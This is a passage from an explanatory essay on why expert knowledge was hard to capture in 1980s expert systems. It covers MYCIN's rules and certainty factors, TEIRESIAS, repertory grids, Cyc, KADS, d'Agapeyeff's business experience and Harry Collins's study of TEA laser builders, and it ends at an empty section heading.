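# Why human expertise was hard to put into 1980s expert systems, and how sociologists of science explained it

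## Expert systems and the job of the knowledge engineer

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules that its builders take from human specialists. The program stores these rules, along with facts, in a knowledge base, and a separate part, the inference engine, draws conclusions from them. Researchers in artificial intelligence wrote the first expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s, and the approach spread from university laboratories into industry during the 1980s.

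Filling the knowledge base usually took two people. The domain expert was a specialist, such as a physician or an engineer, whose knowledge the system was meant to hold. The knowledge engineer questioned the expert and turned the answers into rules. Builders called this work knowledge acquisition. Knowledge elicitation was the part of it in which they interviewed, observed or tested the expert. Acquisition turned out to be the slowest and least reliable step in building an expert system. Engineers saw this as a technical problem, but several sociologists thought it followed from the nature of expertise and from engineers' assumptions about what knowledge is.

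Knowledge engineering is unusually well documented in the case of MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student at Stanford University, began it in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. In 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe published a long book about the project that covered the team's mistakes as well as its results.

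The opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, explains why MYCIN dealt with antibiotics. Doctors were prescribing them badly. In a 1972 hospital survey, a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients and judged 13 per cent of the decisions rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational. The decision is also hard. A laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify a bacterium, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug based on early signs, such as the organism's shape, how it stains, and the patient's recent history. Specialists in infectious disease do this well, and MYCIN was meant to stand in when a hospital could not reach one.

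### Reasoning backwards through rules

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a knowledge base of 200 rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. In plain English, Rule 37 is that if an organism's identity is not yet certain, and it is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows in the presence of oxygen, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A physician who cannot program can read such a rule and disagree with it.

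The team had learned to keep knowledge apart from code while working on DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from instrument readings. In DENDRAL's first version, a small function returned an element's atomic weight, such as 12 for carbon, and somebody had to rewrite the function whenever a new element or isotope turned up. The programmers recalled in *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the 1984 book, that adding a fact was trivial once they had moved such facts into a table.

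An inference engine can apply rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. MYCIN relied mainly on backward chaining, which starts from a question, finds the rules that could answer it, and then looks for the facts those rules require.

A consultation began with the top rule: if some organism needs treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the laboratory has not found, then list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To apply this rule, the program had to determine whether any organism needed treatment. Rule 90 recommends treating organisms associated with significant disease, but it applies only if the organism is significant. Five more rules help determine that. One of them, Rule 38, counts an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule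 could work out where a sample had come from, so the program printed a question for the physician. It then used the answer to work back up the chain of rules.

MYCIN usually tried to infer a fact from its rules before asking the physician, but for laboratory results it asked first and used rules only if the physician did not have the result. If a rule's first condition failed, the program dropped the rule and skipped the questions its other conditions would have raised. Physicians still complained about the order of the questions, because in their own conversations they gave the site, timing and method of a culture as soon as they mentioned it. The team therefore added a fixed set of opening questions, as *The Evolution of MYCIN’s Rule Form* recounts, and accepted that the program would sometimes ask for facts that a case did not need. The final choice of drug was also hard to express as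 rules, so the team wrote that part largely as an ordinary procedure.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

DENDRAL's rules allowed only yes or no, but Cohen and Axline kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", and the team needed a way to record them. They gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). When a rule's conditions were uncertain, the program multiplied the lowest factor among them by the rule's own factor. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 whose weakest condition had a factor of 0.5 gave its conclusion a factor of 0.4.

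Often two rules supported the same conclusion. If their positive certainty factors are *a* and *b*, the combined factor is

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

A second piece of evidence with strength *b* closes a fraction *b* of the gap between the first piece's strength and certainty. If the first piece has strength 0.6, the gap is 0.4. A second piece of strength 0.4 adds 40% of that gap, or 0.16, for a total of 0.76. The order makes no difference, and the total never passes 1, though it climbs quickly. Five separate rules of strength 0.4 give 0.92.

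Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. At first the program totalled the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might reach 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold below which the program treated a hypothesis as unknown. From about 1977 the team divided the sum of two factors of opposite sign by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values, and the same case came out above 0.99. The theory behind the numbers remained weak. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985), a workshop paper, shows that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicts the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

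The factors looked like probabilities, but they also included judgments about danger. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the 1984 book's chapter on this part of the program, explains that the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because that bacterium often kills and resists most common drugs.

In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper, two members of the project, tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor in the rules rounded to a coarser scale. When the factors could only be 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the recommended treatment in one. When they could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment stayed the same in most cases partly because one drug often covers many organisms, which is a fact about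 medicine rather than the program. Ten cases is also a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the idea that a system depends more on which rules it has than on how precisely it calculates with them.

### Why the expert became the scarce input

Edward Feigenbaum made that idea a principle. He had started DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduced him as "the father of expert systems". As a student he had worked under Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs with Allen Newell and then looked for methods that would work in any field. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum argued instead that a program's power comes chiefly from its specialist knowledge, and only in a very secondary way from the generality or strength of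 its inference method, so programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

He pointed out that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well, whereas a general gift for reasoning, if that were what made people expert, ought to carry over. This is only indirect evidence about machines. PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disorders from breathing tests, is better evidence. The Stanford group replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules that engineers had worked out with a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, using 100 selected cases. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's between roughly 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match on severity. The physiologist had spent less than 50 hours on the work. PUFF was a favourable case, because the field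 was small and many of the inputs were instrument readings, but its new competence came from the 55 rules, since the engine was MYCIN's.

If builders can reuse the engine, most of the work of building the next system goes into its rules. PUFF's rules were not in any medical textbook. Feigenbaum described an expert's knowledge as mostly heuristic, a matter of "good guesses" and good practice where firm facts run out. He thought experts were unaware of much of what they knew. An expert, he said, "knows more than he is aware of knowing." He thought this explained why a doctorate or a medical internship is so much like an apprenticeship. Builders therefore depended on a few busy experts who could not simply write down what the program needed.

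Feigenbaum thought a second person, the knowledge engineer, could uncover the private part of an expert's knowledge by painstaking analysis, provided the expert was working on many specific problems at the time. He coined the term "knowledge engineering" after the British researcher Donald Michie described DENDRAL to him in 1968 as "epistemological engineering".

### From interview to revised rule

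MYCIN's builders learned early that asking the physicians Cohen and Axline to "tell us all that you know" was "totally useless". The two were not used to analysing their own clinical reasoning, the builders wrote in *The Evolution of MYCIN’s Rule Form*. Discussing particular difficult patients worked better. The engineers pressed the physicians to justify each question and decision, then picked out single inferences from the answers that could serve as rules.

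*Knowledge Engineering* describes a six-step loop that followed the interview. The expert tells the engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer changes the knowledge base, reruns old cases to check for new problems, and discusses any with the expert. The expert then tries new cases until a fault appears, and the two begin again. They stop when a substantial number of new cases has run without a fault.

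Randall Davis, a graduate student on the project, wrote a program named TEIRESIAS to take over part of the knowledge engineer's job. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis 1979) reproduces a TEIRESIAS session from 18 December 1975 that shows such a cycle. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule from MYCIN, and the log gives the expert's name as "Dr. Davis". The session therefore illustrates how the cycle should go, but it is poor evidence of how physicians behaved in it.

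The trial case was a patient with a blood infection. MYCIN listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objected that *Pseudomonas* did not belong on the list and that two others, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a kind of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS traced the *Pseudomonas* to Rule 184, which gives weak support to that organism when its broader category is unknown. The expert replied that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae. Two existing rules might have led to that conclusion, but one applied to very young infants with meningitis and the other to infections caught in hospital, and this patient fitted neither. The expert accepted both rules as they stood, so a rule was missing. He now had to say what marked the organism in this patient as one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a much narrower question than what he knew about blood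 infections. Davis valued this narrowing because an expert may be stating such a rule for the first time.

Under the draft rule, MYCIN would conclude Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 if the infection was a primary one of the blood and the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS at first misread the two typed conditions as four, and the expert had to remove the extras. The program then compared the draft with older rules on the same subject. Most of those also had a condition about where the organism had entered the body, so it suggested a third condition, entry through the gut, and the expert agreed. When MYCIN ran the case again with the revised rule, all three errors were gone. With the category settled, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule brought in the two missing organisms. The expert had not thought to mention the third condition, which TEIRESIAS suggested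 because of a regularity in rules the team had already written.

Actual exchanges were less orderly. In February 1976 Victor Yu, the physician who was writing MYCIN's rules for meningitis, defended his certainty factors to his colleagues in a series of electronic messages, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints in full. Yu wanted many small clinical clues to add up to a diagnosis, so he gave them factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, on a scale he had adjusted until the totals crossed the 0.2 threshold when he thought they should. Clancey doubted that anyone could weigh a clue without regard to the others, and made up three rules about rain to show why. A forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain and a cloudy sky each count 0.1 in favour of rain, and summer counts 0.9 against. The formula for combining them gives −0.71. Clancey's own estimate for a cloudy summer day with that forecast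 was +0.5, because he expected neither clouds nor such a forecast in summer and gave both much more weight when they occurred. The formula is sound only if the pieces of evidence do not affect one another's meaning.

Jan Aikins, another member of the group, raised a different worry, which she had discussed with a Stanford professor of infectious diseases. Even if the Stanford specialists could agree on the numbers, specialists on the East Coast probably would not. Yu saw an advantage in this, writing that if a physician elsewhere disagreed and had data, "then we had better know about it". People also had to agree on what the words in the rules meant. One of MYCIN's questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer gave good advice only if the physician at the keyboard understood the word as the rule's writer had. Rule writers could add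 a clarification, but the team admitted that it could not guarantee a shared meaning.

Besides reporting what he knew, Yu had to learn the program's arithmetic and devise a scale that he had never needed at the bedside. The team had first assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others and without understanding how the engine would use it. In *Knowledge Engineering*, it withdrew both assumptions. It had "underestimated" the intellectual effort of building a good knowledge base. The infectious-disease specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely.

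### The bottleneck and what experts cannot tell

At the start of the same chapter, the team wrote in 1984 that experience with DENDRAL had made it obvious that putting specialist knowledge into a program was "a bottleneck in building knowledge-based systems", and cited a 1970 paper by Buchanan and colleagues. The term "bottleneck" stuck. It suggests that the expert already has the knowledge in finished form and that the only difficulty is getting it into the machine. On that view the remedy is to make the transfer easier, and engineers went on to devise better tools and interviewing methods. Yet the team defined knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation" of expertise, and considered the hardest part to be the first, in which the engineer helps the expert form the concepts and structure that the program will use, which sounds more like making knowledge than transferring it.

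Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, had already named the knowledge that Feigenbaum's experts could not pass on. He called it tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out among a thousand others without being able to say how. Feigenbaum's remark about the expert who knows more than he is aware of knowing is very close to this. But Feigenbaum expected patient questioning to bring the hidden knowledge out, whereas Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, so no set of written rules could be complete in itself.

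Sociologists of scientific knowledge study how scientific communities produce knowledge, pass it on and decide what counts as knowledge, often by observing researchers at work. In the laboratories they studied, newcomers seemed to learn much of a science only by working among people who already practised it. Expert systems interested them because a program that did a specialist's whole job from written rules would be evidence against this.

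## Engineers saw a bottleneck that better methods would widen

Engineers had good reasons to treat knowledge acquisition as a communication problem. MYCIN's physicians knew how to treat infections, and the program improved whenever it received one of their inferences in usable form, so the difficulty seemed to be getting knowledge from the physicians into the program. The knowledge engineer knew far less medicine than the physician, which made misunderstandings inevitable, and the MYCIN team suspected that the words a specialist uses with a novice are too crude for expert work. The team's *Knowledge Engineering* called communication between expert and program "very slow" and listed the long cycle of writing, testing and correcting rules among the key problems in building an expert system.

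The team also had reason for optimism. Once an engineer and an expert had agreed on the basic concepts of a field, they could produce rules fairly quickly, and they worked faster as each learned something about the other's work. If interviewing was the slow part, engineers could ask better questions or write a program to ask them. They could also skip the interview, for instance by using rule induction, in which a program derives rules from cases the expert has already decided.

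Knowledge acquisition became a research field of its own. John Boose and Brian Gaines founded the Knowledge Acquisition Workshops in 1986, at the height of commercial excitement about expert systems. They planned the first workshop for about 40 specialists, but Gaines (2000) recalled in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that they received about 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. By 2000, the series and its European and Pacific offshoots had held 30 meetings and published over 1,000 papers.

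### Interviews and thinking aloud

The simplest remedy was to interview experts in a more structured way. In casual conversation, a mechanic who diagnoses cars that will not start may say that she checks the battery first. In a structured interview, the engineer follows up every such remark with prepared questions about why she checks the battery, what she would see if it were flat, what she would do next if it were not, and when she would skip the check. Her answers supply the conditions, conclusions and exceptions that a rule needs.

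Her answers may still not describe what she does. Ian Neale complained in a review of the field, *First generation expert systems* (1988), that builders tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. One way to avoid relying on those accounts is to have the expert think aloud while she works on a real case. The engineer records what she says and later searches the transcript for concepts and inferences.

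The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had supplied the theory for this in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report fairly reliably what they are attending to at the moment, but are less reliable when asked afterwards to explain their reasons. Practice, however, makes many steps automatic, and people cannot report these steps because they no longer attend to them. A mechanic who hears at once that a starter motor has failed has no intermediate reasoning to say aloud. The method therefore reveals least about the skills an expert has practised most.

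Neale concluded that every technique had some value but none was always better than the others. He advised engineers to choose according to the field, the task, the expert and the knowledge engineer. The advice is sensible, but following it takes a good deal of judgment.

### Repertory grids

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to find out how his patients saw the people in their lives. Knowledge engineers borrowed it because experts only had to make comparisons, which most people find easier than stating rules.

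The mechanic begins by naming some things to compare, which Kelly called elements. Let them be four reasons why a car will not start: a flat battery, a failed starter motor, an empty fuel tank and worn spark plugs. The engineer picks three and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Given the battery, the starter and the tank, she might answer that a flat battery or a failed starter leaves the engine barely turning, whereas with an empty tank it turns normally. Kelly's name for such a contrast was a construct. She then rates all four faults on it, from 1 at one end to 5 at the other, and the engineer picks another three. After four rounds the grid might look like this:

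| Rated 1 | Flat battery | Failed starter | Empty tank | Worn plugs | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine barely turns, or not at all | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Engine turns normally |
| Headlights dim | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Headlights bright |
| Driver can fix it at the roadside | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Car needs a garage |
| Fault in the starting circuit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Fault in the fuel or ignition |

A program can now look for patterns. The top and bottom rows differ by a total of 1 point out of a possible 16 (four faults, with ratings at most 4 points apart), so they match by 1 − 1/16, or about 94 per cent. This suggests a rule the mechanic never stated: if the engine turns normally, the fault is in the fuel or ignition. The program can also compare columns. An empty tank and worn plugs differ by only 3 points, a match of 81 per cent, and no other pair of faults matches by more than 44 per cent,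 so the program prompts her for a way to tell those two apart. She might reply that worn plugs usually make the engine misfire for weeks beforehand, and that becomes a fifth row.

The grid has produced a rule and a distinction without anyone asking the mechanic how she thinks. But the rule holds only for the four faults she happened to name. If the timing belt has snapped, the engine still turns, but the fault is in neither the fuel nor the ignition. Users of the finished system must also be able to tell an engine that barely turns from one that turns normally. The mechanic learned to do this by ear, and users can't learn it from the ratings.

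### Programs that interview the expert

Boose, who worked at Boeing, wrote a program that ran the whole grid procedure. His Expertise Transfer System, or ETS, asked the expert for elements and constructs, analysed the ratings and produced a first prototype in about two hours without a knowledge engineering team. It was designed for analysis problems, such as diagnosis, where the expert chooses among known answers. The prototype was only a draft, though, and the MYCIN team had found that much of the labour comes later, in testing and repair.

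TEIRESIAS, which helped an expert trace a MYCIN error to a missing rule, worked on that later stage. Davis compared the expert to a teacher who keeps setting a student new problems and corrects the mistakes. He said the comparison assumed that somebody had already built and debugged the inference engine and chosen a sound general approach to the problem, and that the expert could learn to think in the program's terms. TEIRESIAS could then help the expert add to the program's knowledge, but it could not help if the framework was wrong.

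The MYCIN team considered the framework the hardest part, and ROGET, a successor to MYCIN, addressed that directly. ROGET, which *Knowledge Engineering* describes as a recent experiment, prompted the expert to describe the structure of a new field before any rules existed. It contained no knowledge of the field itself, but it did contain information about how earlier knowledge bases were organised, such as their frequent separation of "hard" evidence from instruments and "soft" evidence from what people report. Tom Gruber, then a doctoral student, tried a different approach. His program tracked an expert's decisions while the expert worked through a case, and prompted for a justification of each one. In one experiment, a heart surgeon used it to explain how to treat a patient with signs of heart disease, and the program needed a fair amount of knowledge about diagnosis before it could produce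 the questions. Gruber's web page *Knowledge Acquisition* still gives the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems did not become ubiquitous, and describes learning such strategy directly from experts as an unsolved problem.

All these programs needed a structure that people had already worked out, whether a list of elements, a set of working rules or a stock of older designs. The programs then made it easier to add to that structure. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who observed knowledge engineers at work, later took their wish to automate the interview as a sign that they hardly counted talking to people as real work.

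Faster ways of getting knowledge from experts are also of limited use if that knowledge changes between sessions. Mildred Shaw had a group of geologists build models of the same field, then review one another's models and, twelve weeks later, their own. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) reports that one geologist understood only about three-fifths of her own earlier model. She understood 31.2 per cent of one colleague's model and agreed with 8.3 per cent of it. Menzies chose these figures to show how low the scores could go, so they are not averages. Misunderstanding between expert and engineer cannot explain them, because all the geologists were experts.

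### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a Stanford-trained computer scientist, thought the trouble lay in knowledge that experts and engineers never mention because everyone has it. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they tended to fail abruptly on cases just outside what their rules covered, where a person would fall back on common sense. Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd named both problems in the title of their 1986 article, *CYC: Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks*.

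Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas, and later moved it to its own company, Cycorp. His staff wrote everyday knowledge by hand in a formal logic, such as "a mother is older than her child" or "a person cannot be in two places at once". A program with the first rule could flag a hospital record that listed a patient as younger than her son, which a program with only medical knowledge would accept. Lenat believed that once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading, with people on hand to help.

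In 1986, according to a Time-Life book on artificial intelligence, Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) puts the actual effort over four decades at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The counts of rules and assertions are not directly comparable, because an assertion can be a simple fact, but the labour was nearly six times his estimate. Liu judges the project a failure because Cyc never reached the point where it could go on learning by itself. Lenat, who died in 2023, did not consider it a failure. In a paper that year with the psychologist Gary Marcus, he argued that language models needed the kind of explicit, checkable reasoning that Cyc could provide.

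Liu's verdict is hard to dispute if Cyc is judged by its original aim, and by 2026 language models had picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it out as logic. It is less clear what Cyc's failure shows about tacit knowledge. If common sense were a finite list of facts that nobody had bothered to write down, one might expect the end to be in sight after forty years of writing, and it was not. But Cyc's reasoning methods may have been at fault as well as its contents, and the project was never run as an experiment that could separate the effects of each.

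### From transferring knowledge to building models

By then, some builders of expert systems had stopped believing in the bottleneck. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), William Clancey called it "a wrong and misleading metaphor" and wrote that knowledge "is not a substance that can be stored". He argued that an engineer and an expert who build a knowledge base are making a model, often the first anyone has made of the subject.

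Clancey thought the model represented something in the world, such as an electronic circuit or a diseased body, and the expert was an informant about how that thing tends to behave. One of his examples was a computer at Stanford that crashed every autumn, when the first October rains wet the telephone lines to Santa Cruz and the machine received a flood of spurious signals. The fault arose from the interaction between the machine and its surroundings, so nobody could have found it in the computer's blueprints or fixed it by swapping circuit boards. Someone who had worked with the machine for several years could have explained it.

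Clancey took the same view of expertise. When observers say that a physician "knows" a diagnostic strategy, they are summing up how the physician behaves over many cases, with particular patients, instruments and colleagues. The physician's head need not contain the strategy as a set of stored statements. Clancey compared this with tennis elbow, which no one can explain from the arm alone or the game alone, since it develops over a history of playing. On his account, a model should be judged by whether it suits its purpose, for example whether a diagnosis accounts for the symptoms that need explaining, and it makes no sense to ask whether a rule is a true copy of what was in the expert's mind.

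Clancey's earlier work on MYCIN had given the argument a practical side. Studer, Benjamins and Fensel (1998) explain in *Knowledge Engineering: Principles and Methods* that MYCIN's rules mixed medical facts with strategy, such as considering common causes before rare ones, and gave no adequate reasons for either. This made the knowledge base slow and difficult to maintain. Clancey compared several early expert systems and found that many reasoned in the same three steps, which he named heuristic classification. A program first abstracts from the data (41 °C becomes "high temperature"), then matches the abstraction to a broad class of answer ("infection"), and finally refines that to a specific one ("influenza"). The pattern isn't specific to medicine, so engineers can reuse it in other fields.

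A pattern of this kind also tells the engineer what to ask for. Studer and colleagues give the example of SALT, a tool for design problems, which engineers used to build a system that configured lifts. SALT assumed that a designer proposes a value for some part, checks it against constraints and, if it breaks one, applies a fix. The expert therefore filled in forms for proposals, constraints and fixes. One entry set the width of the panel beside a centre-opening door:

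(platform width − opening width) / 2.

A platform 200 cm wide with a centred opening of 110 cm leaves 45 cm on each side. The form also had a space for the reason, and the expert explained that centre-opening doors look best in the middle of the platform. An open question about lift design would probably not have produced that remark. But SALT could help only if someone had first recognised that the job was of this type, and Studer and colleagues admit that no one had a reliable way to tell which method fits which task.

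The best-known European form of the modelling approach was KADS, a method that Bob Wielinga, Joost Breuker and others began developing at the University of Amsterdam. Angele, Fensel and colleagues, in *Developing Knowledge-Based Systems with MIKE*, trace the change of view to a 1984 proposal by Wielinga and Breuker. A KADS engineer described the expertise in separate layers before writing any program. The domain layer held the concepts and facts of the field, the inference layer held the steps of reasoning and the data each step needed, and the task layer held the goals and the order of the steps. An engineer could then use the same inference and task layers for diagnosing heart disease or a faulty machine, changing only the domain layer. The later version, CommonKADS, added models of the organisation where the system would run, the people and programs that would carry out its tasks, and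 the communication between them.

Studer and colleagues concede much of the sociologists' criticism. They write that the transfer approach was wrong to assume that acquisition means collecting knowledge that already exists, because experts' work relies partly on tacit knowledge. They accept that any model is only an approximation, that it depends on the knowledge engineer's own interpretations, and that the modelling never strictly ends. Yet they still aim at a program whose results are comparable to an expert's. They say the expert's hidden skill is "not directly accessible", but that the engineer can build up and structure a substitute for it. KADS also still relied on the assumption that expertise has a stable structure that an analyst can divide into types. None of this answered the doubt that written rules could do a specialist's whole job.

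Clancey wrote that descriptions of an expert's procedure really describe a social system, and that builders of practical tools should study how teams of people solve problems together. He also thought researchers should give up the idea that stored descriptions of the world could generate humanlike intelligence. But he still thought the models were useful, since an expert system could be a good tool for people at work without being a copy of any of them.

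The evidence that modelling eased acquisition is mixed. Menzies cites a study of one toolkit of reusable methods in which nine applications took between 1 and 17 days to build, against 63 to 250 days without it. However, he notes that the study had poor control over what the developers produced. In another experiment, people extracted knowledge from transcripts of a doctor questioning a patient. Some used a mature KADS model of diagnosis, and others used a description so vague that it should have been useless. The two groups did not differ significantly.

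Menzies also describes Garvan ES-1, an Australian expert system that interpreted biochemical test results. The testing equipment did not change during the system's lifetime, so if the experts' knowledge had been a fixed stock, the corrections should eventually have stopped. After years of maintenance, the experts were still finding major errors and adding to the rules, and some initially simple rules had become long and confusing. The data could not show whether growth was slowing towards a limit. The sponsors of its much larger successor, PIERS, budgeted permanently for maintenance and expected an expert to review its diagnoses and change some of its rules every day. Their decision fits the modelling view better than the transfer view.

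### D'Agapeyeff's dissent

Not everyone who built expert systems had found elicitation hard. Alex d'Agapeyeff had founded Expertech, a British company that sold tools for building such systems on personal computers, and his experience covered some 2,000 knowledge bases. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* (1988), he proposed that elicitation can be easy, hard or "virtually impossible", depending on who the expert is and what kind of expertise the builder wants. He had found that it was seldom a serious problem in business.

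D'Agapeyeff wanted what he called know-how, the rules of thumb by which veterans of a job make most of their decisions. In an early trial, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions, and they agreed on draft knowledge bases that were far from complete. A Finnish bank used about 3,000 rules to support decisions on loans to farmers, and British Petroleum sent a program for diagnosing burner faults to 30 refineries. D'Agapeyeff could not understand where researchers had got the idea that experts are inarticulate and quickly bored. He wrote that a willing expert with the right prompting "will exhaust any knowledge engineer".

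The prompting was central to his method. He doubted that unprompted interviews were a good way to collect rules, because people do not recall know-how by an effort of will or in answer to a simple question. Instead, the engineer got a rough program running as soon as possible and let the expert see it make mistakes. When an unusual combination of facts produced a wrong answer, the expert would at once state a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. The method still missed things. In the last stages of one project, an engineer heard of "blue widgets" for the first time, in a chance remark.

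The rules experts gave were often not those in the manual. The law on small estates reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, and a conventional program would have applied that limit exactly. An expert at a financial institution would treat an estate of £5,200 as if it were under the limit, because the safeguards were already in place. D'Agapeyeff also warned against taking the expert from head office. Miners who diagnose faults underground take great care to keep dirt out of control units, because opening one may mean taking an entire coal-cutting machine out of the mine for cleaning. Staff at head office may not fully appreciate this.

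These cases suggest that experts left much of their knowledge unsaid because nobody had asked for it, as Feigenbaum had supposed, and not because it was impossible to put into words. But d'Agapeyeff had tools to sell, and he acknowledged that his evidence was mainly anecdotal and that not all the 2,000 knowledge bases were complete. He thought the knowledge his company had elicited was inferior, in quality and quantity, to what a single expert knows. His customers also asked less of their programs than MYCIN's builders had. Many of the programs were checklists or aids for people who already worked in the field and could supply whatever the rules left out.

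A later case that Gaines quotes had the same arrangement. At a fermentation plant run by the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system took over part of the work done by a specialist called Phil, saving him 40 hours a month. Phil was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he would have reached from the same data. Whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain, it paged him or an assistant.

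An editorial in the journal that published d'Agapeyeff's commentary, *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, discussed it alongside Neale's review and described a gulf between researchers and industry wide enough to cause serious concern. The bottleneck had "motivated an army of research workers", but it was very unclear whether industry used their results. Part of the gulf came from the choice of problems. A business could choose a narrow task and a willing expert, as d'Agapeyeff advised. When know-how proved too intangible to program, he advised changing the project's scope. This kept his customers out of trouble but did not explain why some expertise was virtually impossible to elicit.

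## Collins argued that expertise belongs to communities

Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, had an explanation for why some expertise is hard to elicit. He argued that an expert's rules work only among people who share a way of life in which the rules make sense, and that a computer does not share it. He came to this view by studying physicists, about ten years before he tried to build an expert system himself.

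### Seven laboratories and a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser among British physicists. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric-pressure) laser ran on carbon dioxide at a much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers, in the hope of more power. At that pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by firing pulses too brief for an arc to form, across the laser instead of along it. It had a working model in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The device was fairly small, the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

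By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Another group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

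Secrecy explains part of this. The university laboratories saw one another as competitors, and one scientist told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always includes enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it.

But the builders also did not know which details they ought to pass on. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved profile of the electrodes, and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very exactly. A British group found them impossible to make. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.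 In another laboratory, the laser worked because of a transformer's inductance (its resistance to changes in current), which people then thought unimportant. A Canadian scientist spotted this only because he had built such lasers before.

Collins's best-known example is the wire lead to the laser's top electrode, which had to be short because a long one has too much inductance. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a later account by Collins, in which early builders did not necessarily know this, but those who copied a working laser also copied its short lead. A circuit diagram would not have helped them, because it shows which parts a wire connects but not how long the wire is. Even a scientist who had one working laser had difficulty building a second.

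*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that nobody at the time knew anything about the lead, so there was no knowledge to be tacit. Collins's general reply to such doubts is that knowing something means being able to do it, as with riding a bicycle. Whether this counts as knowledge matters little for expert systems. Even if every laser builder in Britain had cooperated, the patient questioning that Feigenbaum recommended would not have uncovered a rule about the lead.

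Collins's sample of seven laboratories was small, and he acknowledged that such a new technique suited his argument unusually well. He also mentioned a later article that gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that planned to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Written instructions had evidently improved as people understood the laser better. The history of one laser was not enough to support Collins's much broader conclusion that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle".

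### An expert system for growing crystals

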